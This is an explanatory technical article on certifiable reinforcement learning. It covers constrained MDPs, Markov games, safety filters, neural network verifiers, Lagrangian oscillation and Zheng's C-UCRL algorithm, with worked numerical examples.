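# Certifiable reinforcement learning: guarantees of safety and of performance against other agents

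## Background: policies, constraints, games and certificates

Certifiable reinforcement learning aims to train decision-making programs by trial and error and to prove properties of their behavior. The proof might show that a robot arm never leaves a permitted region, or that no opponent can gain more than a small amount against a trained player. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives neither guarantee, because a trained program's good score describes only the measured runs.

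A certificate is evidence for a stated claim that a second party can check without trusting the training that produced the program. Some papers use the word more loosely. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) defines a certificate as information that lets an algorithm quantify the quality of its own solution. Under this definition, even a mediocre solution can have a certificate, if the certificate correctly bounds the solution's quality.

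### The learning loop

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent makes decisions that act on a system called the environment. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing the rule for picking actions that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

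The usual model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $r(s, a)$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A guarantee derived from an MDP relies on that assumption and on the accuracy of the transition probabilities.

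A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and it is often a neural network. It may always choose the same action in a given state, or it may choose at random with fixed probabilities. A policy of this form is memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the current state. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) also distinguishes policies that use a bounded window of past observations and those that use the whole history.

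The return is the total reward collected over one run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, three successive rewards of 1 give a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_0 = s]$. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), reward measures immediate performance and value measures long-run performance, so many learning algorithms focus on estimating values accurately. Many of the difficulties discussed below arise because value is an expectation.

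### Why a good score is no guarantee

During training, an agent learns which actions earn reward by trying them. Trying actions with unknown consequences is called exploration, and on a physical machine it can cause damage. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Turchetta (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, wrote that engineers rarely applied learning algorithms to safety-critical systems because most of these algorithms explore all possible actions. Exploration also makes performance erratic. Dann, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Certificates*, noted that results can vary drastically during learning and that existing algorithms gave little information about the current policy before running it. Their algorithm gives a bound on the return of the next episode, so that a person can intervene if the bound is too low.

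Engineers often freeze the policy at deployment, which stops exploration, but the policy may then meet conditions that training did not include. A guarantee about learning therefore does not automatically cover deployment, and a guarantee about the frozen policy does not bound the harm the agent did during training. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) certifies a frozen policy's performance on a new task, provided that the task comes from the same distribution as the tasks used to derive the certificate. The paper leaves transfer from simulation to the real world, where that condition may fail, to future work.

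Even with identical conditions, an average can hide rare disasters. Take a robot that carries parcels across a warehouse by one of two routes. The long route earns 10 on every trip. The short route crosses a walkway that staff use. It earns 12 on 999 trips out of 1,000, and on the remaining trip the robot hits someone, for a reward of −100. The expected reward of the short route is

$$0.999 \times 12 + 0.001 \times (-100) = 11.888,$$

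so an agent that maximises expected reward will take the short route every time. Testing may not expose the problem either, since 100 trips in a row pass without a collision about 90% of the time.

A measured score can miss the effects of deliberate interference as well as rare events. Everett and colleagues point out that small changes to sensor inputs, from noise or an attacker, are often enough to change a neural network's decision, and they cite a demonstration in which such changes made an autonomous vehicle swerve into another lane. An attacker looks for inputs that cause bad decisions, so the frequency of such inputs in ordinary testing is a poor guide to their frequency under attack.

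### Constraints

One response to the warehouse problem is a larger penalty. The collision would have to cost more than 1,988 before the long route came out ahead, and a designer can work out that figure only by already knowing how often collisions happen. A constrained MDP (CMDP) avoids the guesswork by keeping harm out of the trade-off with reward. It adds one or more cost functions to the MDP, each with a limit, and asks for the best policy among those that respect the limits:

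$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(\pi) \le d_i \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward per step over the long run, $C_i(\pi)$ is the expected cost of type $i$ per step, and $d_i$ is the limit on that cost. Other versions use expected totals over an episode instead of averages.

Suppose that each trip is one step, that a collision has cost 1, and that the limit on expected cost is 0.0002, or two collisions in 10,000 trips. Always taking the short route has an expected cost of 0.001, which exceeds the limit. The long route has no cost and earns 10. The best policy takes the short route with probability 0.2 on each trip, so its expected cost equals the limit and it earns $0.2 \times 11.888 + 0.8 \times 10 \approx 10.38$ on average. An ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but a CMDP may not.

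The example also shows that a CMDP constraint guarantees little about any single trip. A policy that satisfies it can still hit two people in every 10,000 trips on average. If even one collision is unacceptable, the designer needs a hard constraint, which the system must satisfy at every step. Most methods for hard constraints need some knowledge of how the system moves.

### Other agents

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the environment as everything outside the agent, which includes other drivers, traders or players. An MDP has fixed transition probabilities, but the actual probabilities change once these other parties start to learn or respond.

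A Markov game makes the other agents explicit. It has states and transition probabilities like an MDP, but several agents act at once, their joint action determines the next state, and each agent has its own reward function. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's reward is the negative of the other's. What a policy earns now depends on the policies of the others. A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most while the strategies of the others stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which everyone is already playing a best response, so that nobody gains by deviating alone. In symbols, $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $\pi_i'$,

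$$J_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^*),$$

where $\pi_{-i}^*$ stands for the strategies of all the players other than $i$.

A game with one state and two actions for each player illustrates the idea. A security robot chooses one of two gates to guard, and an intruder chooses one to enter. When they choose the same gate, the robot always catches the intruder at the north gate but only half the time at the south gate, which is wide. The table gives the robot's expected reward, which is the probability of a catch. The intruder's reward is the negative of the robot's.

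| | Intruder enters north | Intruder enters south |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot guards north** | 1 | 0 |
| **Robot guards south** | 0 | 0.5 |

If the robot guards north with probability $p$, it catches a northern intruder with probability $p$ and a southern one with probability $0.5(1 - p)$. These probabilities are equal at $p = 1/3$, where the robot catches a third of intruders whichever gate they choose. Any other $p$ lowers the chance of a catch at one gate, and a clever intruder would choose that gate. The same calculation for the intruder shows that it should also choose north with probability 1/3. These two strategies form the Nash equilibrium of the game, and the catch rate of 1/3 is the value of the game.

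Suppose the robot trains against an intruder who always enters north. It learns to guard north and scores a perfect 1 in every test, but catches nobody once the intruder switches gates. Letting both sides learn does not necessarily help. If they take turns switching to their best responses, the intruder goes south, the robot follows, the intruder returns north, and the cycle repeats without end. A method for games may therefore need two separate guarantees, one that training reaches an equilibrium and one that opponents can gain little against the final strategy.

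In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game against every possible opponent. The guarantee is weaker with other reward structures, where a Nash equilibrium ensures only that no player can gain by deviating alone, and guarantees a player nothing if the others play something else. For example, when two cars arrive at a crossing together, "the first goes and the second waits" is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. If each driver follows the equilibrium in which that driver goes first, the cars crash.

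### Where the term comes from

The name "certifiable reinforcement learning" comes from a research project on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. In the project's poster, *Certifiable reinforcement learning for cyber-physical systems*, Samuel Coogan of Georgia Tech and Samuel Burden and Lillian Ratliff of the University of Washington set out to lay the theoretical and computational foundation for certifying learning algorithms that control such systems. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded the Washington side 666,254 US dollars, with a budget period from September 2018 to August 2021. The motive, according to the award abstract, was that learning algorithms were "not yet mature enough to guarantee performance" in this setting.

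Two features of these systems made the problem hard. Many are hybrid, meaning their state changes smoothly for a while and then jumps, as when a walking robot's foot strikes the ground. Many also contain several decision-makers, some of them human, who have incomplete information. The researchers planned three testbeds: simulated traffic networks, teams of flying and ground robots working with people on scale models of bridges and tunnels, and robots operated remotely by a single person. Much of the planned theory concerned convergence, meaning whether and where a learning process settles down.

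In a four-part doctoral thesis under Ratliff, *Certifiable Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng (2021) argued that existing algorithms lacked guarantees of satisfying safety constraints and of converging when several learners interact.

- Vertex Networks handle constraints that the designer knows in advance, by building them into the policy network so that its output is always an allowed action.
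- C-UCRL handles costs that the agent must discover for itself, and keeps them within their limits during learning with high probability, provided that the transition probabilities are known.
- Stackelberg actor-critic treats two components of a single learning agent, one that chooses actions and one that estimates their value, as the leader and follower in a game, with a proof of local convergence.
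- Stackelberg MADDPG carries the leader-follower idea over to two competing agents, and rests on experiments rather than a theorem.

Claims about safety and claims about equilibrium play have the same form. A hard safety claim is that the system stays in its permitted region for every disturbance within a stated range. An equilibrium claim is that a player can gain at most a stated amount by switching to any other strategy. Both cover every case in a defined set, including cases that were never run, whereas a measured score covers only the cases that were.

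The mathematics overlaps as well. Some of the safety methods that Zheng reviews treat the disturbance as an opponent and solve the resulting min-max problem. These methods can find the largest possible safe set, but they scale poorly to large systems. On a smaller scale, Everett and colleagues similarly choose the action with the best worst-case value over all the true states that could have produced a corrupted sensor reading.

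The parallel is weaker for convergence. A local convergence theorem guarantees, under its assumptions, that training updates lead to an equilibrium if they start close enough to it. It does not quantify how much an opponent could gain against the particular network that a finite training run produced, which requires examining the network itself.

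## Stating the claim to be certified

Nobody can prove or refute the statement "the robot is safe" because it doesn't specify which program controls the robot, what counts as unsafe, where the robot starts or how long it must remain safe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls treating safety as a single concept a common mistake, and recommends deciding what kind of safety a task requires before choosing an algorithm. An aviation authority's certification is a broader judgement that may draw on many separate claims.

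### The parts of a claim

A complete claim specifies an object, a property, the starting states, a model of the environment with its disturbances, a time span, a kind of guarantee and a checker. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) makes a detailed claim whose object is a learned policy combined with a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and changes any that could lead to failure. The filter relies on a backup controller and an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system can always stay within by taking some allowed action at each step.

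Before each action, the filter predicts whether the backup controller could still bring the system back to the invariant set within a fixed number of steps. If the predicted probability of success is at least $1 - \varepsilon_t$, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. The theorem then gives, for every starting state $x(0)$ in a set $X_0$,

$$\Pr\big(x(t) \in X_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } t \le T\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \varepsilon_t.$$

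The bound is the sum of the risks at the individual steps. To keep the total risk to 0.01 over 1,000 steps, the filter can allow a risk of only 0.00001 at each step.

| Part | Entry in Goodall and Belardinelli's claim |
|---|---|
| Object | Learned policy, filter and backup controller together |
| Property | The state stays in a safe set that excludes known obstacles |
| Starting states | Every state in $X_0$, which lies inside the invariant set |
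| Model and disturbances | Unknown smooth dynamics, disturbances within known bounds, Gaussian sensor noise of known variance |
| Time span | $T$ steps, during training and afterwards, once the learned model of the dynamics is well calibrated |
| Promise | Probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ |
| Checker | The filter's own predictions, and the software that computed the invariant set |

An assessor should question two of these entries. One is the assumption that the backup controller keeps the system in the invariant set under every possible sequence of sensor noise. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a linear controller can hardly satisfy this assumption literally. The filter also approximates its multi-step predictions with Gaussian distributions, so the true risk of a step may differ from the computed risk.

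The property to be certified needs to be stated as carefully as the probability that it holds. Many methods label single states as safe or unsafe, but no single state shows that a vehicle's average speed over some period was too high. For this reason, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) labels whole trajectories. Designers also sometimes weaken the property. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that in practice many specifications require only "legal" safety, which does not count unavoidable collisions caused by others, so a car with that guarantee can still be in a crash.

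Every claim also depends on some assumption about how the system moves. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why data alone cannot replace that assumption. Given a plan (a fixed sequence of control actions), a simulator and a few measured transitions of the real system, its checker computes a tube, meaning a region for each time step that should contain the real trajectory. Suppose the plan passes through a point with no measurements. Two possible systems can agree with every measurement and still differ at that point, one pushing the state a distance $a$ to the left and the other $a$ to the right. A tube that covers both must be at least $2a$ wide, and the data put no limit on $a$. A checker that is right about every system consistent with the data must therefore decline to answer or return an infinitely wide tube.

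Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a bound on how fast the simulator's error can change. For example, suppose the measured error at one point is 0.10 metres, the measurement is accurate to 0.01 metres, and the error changes by at most 0.5 metres per metre of distance. At a point 0.4 metres away, the error lies between $0.10 - 0.01 - 0.20 = -0.11$ and $0.10 + 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.31$ metres. Measurements can refute the assumed bound but cannot prove that it holds between the measured points, so the claim should state the bound as an assumption.

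### Always, with a probability, or on average

A guarantee that something always holds must cover every disturbance in a stated range, so the range must have limits. If the wind can blow with any strength, a strong enough gust would push a drone out of any bounded region. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) therefore constrains the expected state when the noise is unbounded. This keeps the problem solvable but no longer guarantees that the actual state meets the constraint.

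As in the warehouse example, a limit on expected cost guarantees little about any single episode. If the limit is 0.01 expected crashes per episode, a policy with an independent 1% chance of crashing in each episode meets it exactly, and a certificate saying so is correct. Yet the policy's chance of completing 100 episodes without a crash is only $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

The limit also leaves open how the harm is spread. A policy that has ten collisions in one episode out of a thousand, and none in the others, meets the same limit. To control how often bad episodes happen, a designer can use a chance constraint,

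$$\Pr\big(\text{total cost of an episode} \le d\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, adopt this form because a limit on expected cost may not control the probability of rare, very costly runs. An expected-cost limit can still imply a limit on probability. If the expected number of crashes per episode is at most 0.01, the probability of at least one crash is also at most 0.01. The reverse does not hold, because if one episode in 200 has ten crashes and the rest have none, the probability of a crash is 0.005 but the expected number is 0.05. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a well-chosen expected-cost constraint can imply a probabilistic one, although the two are not equivalent.

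### Every run of an algorithm, or one trained policy

A claim that includes a probability must also state what is random. Suppose two suppliers both advertise 99% safety. The first has a theorem that, in at least 99% of training runs, a learning algorithm produces a policy that never crashes. The second has a certificate that one trained policy completes at least 99% of its episodes without a crash.

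A customer who copies the second supplier's policy onto 500 robots, each running one episode a day, should expect up to five crashes a day. With the first supplier's policy, the customer will probably see none. But if that supplier's training run was one of the unlucky 1%, all 500 robots share the fault and may crash in every episode. Running more episodes does not reduce this risk, because every episode uses the policy from the same training run.

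Zheng defines safety for C-UCRL as a property of the algorithm, which is $\delta$-safe if, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every policy it executes keeps the expected average costs within their limits. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result with probability $1 - 2\delta$ over the randomness of learning. They point out that the guarantee is on expected cost, so a single run can exceed the limit even when learning goes well.

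Lu and Yi's guarantee contains two probabilities. The outer one is over the samples from which the algorithm learns its model, and the inner one is over the episodes of the resulting policy. If both are 99%, a newly trained policy fails in its first episode with probability at most $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0199$. If a report gives only "99%", readers can't tell which of the two probabilities it refers to.

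Some theorems about algorithms hold only as the number of training updates goes to infinity. Lagrangian methods, which raise or lower a penalty on cost as learning proceeds, approach a policy that meets the constraints, but in general they have no guarantee of meeting them during training. Vignola and colleagues make the same point about many algorithms for constrained MDPs. Suppose the cost limit is 0.01 and the policy after update $k$ has an expected cost of $0.01 + 1/k$. The cost converges to the limit, but every policy the algorithm produces exceeds it. After 1,000 updates the cost is 0.011, which is 10% too high. Since real training stops after finitely many updates, such a theorem cannot by itself certify a deployed policy.

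### A certified filter around an uncertified policy

Goodall and Belardinelli prove their result without assuming anything about the learned policy, which can be any neural network. An engineer can therefore retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof, as long as the filter and the assumptions stay the same. The certificate covers the network and the filter together, so it no longer holds if someone removes the filter.

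For example, one comparison method in Zheng's experiments trained a simulated hovercraft with a projection step, which replaced each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The hovercraft stayed within its tilt limit throughout training, but without the projection, the trained policy exceeded it. With the strictest limit, 0.01 radians, the hovercraft also failed to reach its target, because the executed actions had differed so much from those the network proposed.

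A filter's certificate also does not cover performance. A filter that hands every decision to the backup controller can satisfy the safety claim while the robot does no useful work.

A monitor can check a certificate while the system runs, so the check need not cover all future behaviour in advance. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that needs no access to the controller. It checks whether the certificate is valid in the region that the system could reach within a short lookahead period, and activates a fail-safe before the system leaves the certified region. Each check covers only that period.

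### The checker

With a certificate, users have to trust the checker instead of the training process. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes an approach in which a neural network learns a candidate certificate from samples and a solver then tests it against the full model. Poor training only produces candidates that the solver rejects, but a faulty solver can accept a false claim.

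Software verifiers sometimes report false properties as true. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight verifiers on 912 tasks. One of them, PeSCo, wrongly reported between 10 and 27 properties as true, depending on how the test set up the mathematical functions. The other seven gave no false proofs, but most left the great majority of tasks undecided.

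Even a verifier with correct mathematics may analyse something other than the deployed network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish the network as a mathematical function from the deployed network, which runs on a computer that rounds every intermediate result. They built networks that detect the order and precision of these operations and behave differently depending on them. These networks misled every verifier they tested. A careful claim therefore specifies the software and hardware that will run the policy.

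A verifier can output its proof for a much simpler program to check, which reduces the amount of code that must be trusted. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that an early proof checker, written in C++, raised the same doubts about rounding and programming errors. Researchers then built a checker that was itself proved correct. Verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees still lack an equivalent.

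*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this annual competition for neural network verifiers awarded 10 points for a correct answer and none for an undecided one, and deducted 150 for a wrong one. When tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to produce a valid counterexample. This rule is practical because anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a false proof receives no penalty if no rival tool finds a counterexample.

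### Safe, but not certifiably safe

A checking method is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it accepts every true one. Useful methods are often sound but incomplete. Krasowski and colleagues describe the provably safe actions in a state as a subset of the safe actions, so a rejected action may still be safe.

This happens in Lu and Yi's algorithm, which rounds the cost of each step up and the total budget down to keep its tables finite. Suppose the budget is 1, the rounding unit is 0.1, and a policy always incurs a cost of 0.31 in each of three steps. Without discounting, its total cost is 0.93, which is within the budget. Rounding raises each cost to 0.4 and the total to 1.2, so the policy fails the test. It would pass with a rounding unit of 0.01, but the algorithm would need about ten times as many budget levels.

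Finer computation does not always help. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study neural networks with at most four neurons per layer, whose output becomes their next input. They ask whether any starting point in a given region ever leads to a given target region, which could be the unsafe set. With no limit on the number of steps, this problem is undecidable, which means no program can answer it correctly in every case.

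It follows that, for any sound proof checker, some safe networks have no proof that the checker can verify. If every safe network had one, a program could search for unsafe runs and proofs side by side and would always find one or the other, which would decide an undecidable problem. Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable, but it is still NP-complete if the limit is small relative to the size of the problem's description, and harder if a short description can specify an enormous number of steps. These are worst-case results, and a particular trained policy may be much easier to verify.

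### Certificates with no content

Suppose a solver certifies that a robot will never leave its permitted region from any state in $X_0$, but the $X_0$ it returns is empty. The claim is vacuously true because there is no starting state from which it could fail, so a sound checker will accept it. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem includes the condition that $X_0$ lies inside the invariant set, but the empty set always meets that condition. A supplier should therefore publish the certified starting set, and a customer should confirm that it contains the states from which the robot will start.

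A certificate can also become uninformative gradually. A tube as wide as the warehouse contains the robot's trajectory but cannot rule out a collision. Huang and colleagues therefore call a tube informative only if its width stays below a threshold that suits the task. A limit of one expected crash per episode is also uninformative if every episode ends at the first crash, because no policy could exceed it.

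Issuing no certificate is better than issuing an empty one. Lu and Yi's algorithm returns "unresolved" when no policy passes its test. Huang and colleagues' method records why it issued no certificate: the data contradicted the assumed error bound, the plan left the region where the bound applies, or the tube came too close to an obstacle. In the last case, an engineer can collect more data near the plan or choose a route with more clearance.

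The main types of claim compare as follows, assuming that their models are correct and their certified starting sets are not empty.

| Type of claim | What it excludes | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe, for every disturbance in a stated range | Any violation from a certified starting state during the stated time | Violations from other starting states or under larger disturbances |
| Safe with probability at least $1 - \delta$ per episode | A failure probability above $\delta$ | Failures of any severity in the remaining episodes, and many failures over a long period of use |
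| Expected cost at most $d$ | Average harm above $d$ | Single episodes with very high cost |
| Algorithm keeps its promise in at least $1 - \delta$ of training runs | A higher share of failed training runs | One unlucky run whose policy fails in every episode |
| Constraint holds in the limit of training | Costs that settle above the limit | Violations by every policy produced in finite time |
| Frozen policy is safe in deployment | Violations by that exact policy, to the degree promised | Harm during training, and any behaviour after retraining |
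| Policy with filter is safe | Violations while the filter runs, to the degree promised | Unsafe behaviour without the filter, and poor performance with it |
| No player gains more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone | A larger gain for any single player | Larger gains for players who deviate together, and low rewards for everyone |
| Unresolved | Nothing | A safe policy or an unsafe one |

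## Keeping expected cost within a limit during learning

When an engineer knows the transition probabilities and the average rewards and costs of a constrained MDP, a standard solver finds the best policy within the cost limit. Staying within the limit is harder when some of these quantities are unknown, because the agent can measure them only by acting.

### The problem as a linear program

A policy's long-run reward and cost depend only on how often it takes each action in each state. Let $y(s,a)$ be the long-run fraction of steps on which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. With mean rewards $\bar r$ and mean costs $\bar c_i$, the best frequencies solve

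$$\max_{y \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a} \bar r(s,a)\, y(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a} y(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, y(s,a) \;\text{ for every } s', \qquad \sum_{s,a} y(s,a) = 1, \qquad \sum_{s,a} \bar c_i(s,a)\, y(s,a) \le d_i .$$

The first condition makes the agent leave each state as often as it enters. The objective and conditions are linear in $y$, so this is a linear program. Its solution gives the policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $y(s,a) / \sum_{a'} y(s,a')$.

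Zheng uses an example with three states arranged in a cycle. In each state the agent can stay, with no reward or cost, or move to the next state. The three moves have mean rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 1.0 and mean costs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. The average cost per step may be at most 0.2.

The agent goes round a cycle, so it makes each of the three moves equally often. If each move takes up a fraction $x$ of all steps, the average reward is $1.8x$ and the average cost is $0.9x$. An agent that always moves has $x = 1/3$, so it earns 0.6 at a cost of 0.3, which is over the limit. The largest $x$ within the limit is $2/9$, at which the agent moves on two thirds of its steps and earns 0.4 at a cost of 0.2.

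Moving with probability 2/3 in every state achieves this, but so do other policies. For example, the agent could always move from two of the states and move from the third with probability 0.4. A full circuit would then take 4.5 steps on average and cost 0.9, which is again 0.2 per step.

### Penalties and Lagrangian methods

A designer who wants to use an ordinary learning algorithm might subtract a penalty from the reward and maximise $r - \lambda c$. In the three-state cycle, the penalised average is

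$$1.8x - 0.9\lambda x = 0.9x\,(2 - \lambda).$$

If $\lambda$ is below 2, the best policy is to always move, which breaks the limit, and if $\lambda$ is above 2, it is to never move, which earns nothing. At exactly 2, every policy scores zero, so the penalty does not favor the right one. In Zheng's simulations, the learner kept moving and exceeded the limit with $\lambda = 1.9$, and stayed in one state forever with $\lambda = 2.1$.

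Lagrangian methods adjust $\lambda$ during training. They look for a saddle point of

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i \big(C_i(\pi) - d_i\big), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

by improving the policy for the current $\lambda$, then raising $\lambda$ if the cost is over the limit and lowering it otherwise. Suppose that $\lambda$ starts at 1.95 in the example, that each round runs the best policy for the current $\lambda$, and that $\lambda$ then changes by the cost minus the limit.

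| Round | $\lambda$ | Best policy | Average cost | Change in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | Always move | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 2.05 | Never move | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.85 | Always move | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 1.95 | Always move | 0.3 | +0.1 |

From round 4 the pattern repeats. Over each set of three rounds, the average cost is exactly 0.2 and the average reward exactly 0.4, as in the optimal solution, but the cost exceeds the limit in two of every three rounds. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers have observed such oscillation in practice, and benchmark tests of Lagrangian methods also show violations.

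Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017. It extends a method that keeps each new policy close to the previous one, and each update searches for a policy that earns more reward within the cost limits. Zheng writes in one passage of the thesis that CPO meets the constraints throughout training, and in another that it guarantees safety only approximately, after enough learning. An assessor should rely on the weaker claim, because CPO estimates costs from sampled runs and an estimate can be too low.

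### Violations that cancel and violations that add up

Whether the oscillating learner counts as safe depends on how the violations are added. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, set out the two usual measures. For policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ and a cost limit $d$, they amount to

$$\text{soft} = \Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(C(\pi_k) - d\big)\Big]_+, \qquad \text{hard} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[C(\pi_k) - d\big]_+,$$

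where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In soft violation, a cheap round pays for an expensive one. In hard violation, every excess counts. After 3,000 rounds of the example, the soft violation is 0 and the hard violation is $2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 200$.

Soft violation suits a budget, such as a vehicle fleet's monthly energy allowance, because using less on one day offsets using more on another. It doesn't suit accidents because, as Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash.

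A bound on hard violation may still permit many bad episodes. For example, a bound of $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes allows a total violation of 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, so the total can keep growing even as the average per episode falls towards zero. Only a hard violation of exactly zero means every policy the agent ran was within the limit.

### C-UCRL: learning with known transitions

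C-UCRL, Zheng's algorithm for known transition probabilities, is designed for zero hard violation. It learns the rewards and the costs, which lie between 0 and 1, and needs a baseline policy that is safe to run from the start and visits every state and action. Episode $k$ has five steps.

1. Run the baseline for $h$ steps.
2. For every state and action, average all the rewards and costs observed so far.
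3. Add a confidence width $u(s,a)$ to each average, with a cap of 1.
4. Solve the linear program with these adjusted rewards and costs.
5. Run the resulting policy for $(k-1)h$ steps.

Adding the width makes the reward estimates optimistic, so actions with little data look attractive. It makes the cost estimates pessimistic, so the same actions also look expensive. The width is

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(SA(m+1)\pi^2 t^3 / 3\delta\big)}{2\max\{1, N(s,a)\}}},$$

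where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $m$ is the number of constraints, $t$ is the current step, $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits, and $\pi$ here is the number 3.14159….

In the three-state cycle with $\delta = 0.1$, the width is about 0.127 after the agent has tried each action 1,000 times in every state. Even if every average is exactly right, a policy that moves on a fraction $f$ of steps has an estimated cost of $0.3f + 0.127$. The limit of 0.2 therefore allows $f \approx 0.24$, for which the true cost is only about 0.07. After 100,000 tries of each action in every state, the width is about 0.015 and the agent can move on 62% of steps, close to the optimal 67%.

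If the width is above 0.2, no policy passes, so the program has no solution. In practice, Zheng keeps running the baseline until a solution exists, but does not prove how long that takes.

C-UCRL is $\delta$-safe. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every true average lies within its confidence width of the estimate in every episode, so the true cost of each action is no higher than its pessimistic estimate. Since the transitions are known, the visit frequencies in the program are also correct, and a policy that meets the limit with pessimistic costs therefore meets it with the true ones. The guarantee covers the average cost that each policy would have if it ran forever, so the cost over an actual stretch of steps can still exceed the limit.

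This caution leads to regret, the reward lost compared with always running the best policy within the limits. By episode $k$ the baseline has run for $kh$ steps, so the widths have shrunk roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$. The learned policy then runs for about $kh$ steps and loses reward at each step in proportion to the widths, so the loss in that episode is of order $\sqrt{k}$. Over $K$ episodes the total loss is of order $K^{3/2}$. Since the total number of steps $T$ grows as $K^2$, the bound on regret grows as $T^{3/4}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. For a run 16 times as long, the bound is about 8 times as large, so the bound on the average loss per step is about half as large.

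The inequality in the regret theorem's condition on $\delta$ appears to be reversed in the thesis. The proof requires $\delta$ to be at least a quantity that shrinks as $h$ grows, so a stricter confidence level requires longer baseline phases. The safety theorem does not depend on this condition.

In simulations of the three-state cycle, the baseline moved with probability 0.2. C-UCRL stayed within the limit throughout and converged to the optimal randomised policy. In a test with one state and two actions, the best policy takes the higher-reward action 75% of the time, and the algorithm never took it more often than that.

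Zheng also tested C-UCRL on two grid worlds, simple models of a rover that should avoid steep slopes. In one, the best policy mixes a rewarding route with a safer one. C-UCRL learned this mixture, while a learner with a fixed penalty chose only one of the routes. In the larger grid, a heavy enough penalty kept the cost within the limit, but with much higher regret. C-UCRL had the correct transition probabilities in all these tests, so they don't show how it performs when those probabilities are wrong.

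### Unknown transitions and the lower bound on violation

Zheng argues that no algorithm can stay within the limits throughout learning if the transitions are unknown. The supporting theorem is that, for any algorithm, there is a CMDP on which the expected total violation after $T$ steps is at least of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$. Here $D$ is the diameter of the MDP, roughly the number of steps needed to travel between the two most distant states.

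The proof turns a known result about reward into one about cost. Take an ordinary MDP that is hard to learn, and let $J^*$ be the best average reward in it. Define the cost of each action as $c = 1 - r$ and set the limit to $d = 1 - J^*$. The total violation is then

$$\sum_{t} (1 - r_t) - T(1 - J^*) = TJ^* - \sum_t r_t,$$

which is exactly the regret in the original MDP. Earlier work had shown that every algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ on some MDP, so every algorithm has at least that much violation on the matching CMDP. The sum on the left is the kind that lets violations cancel, and hard violation can only be larger.

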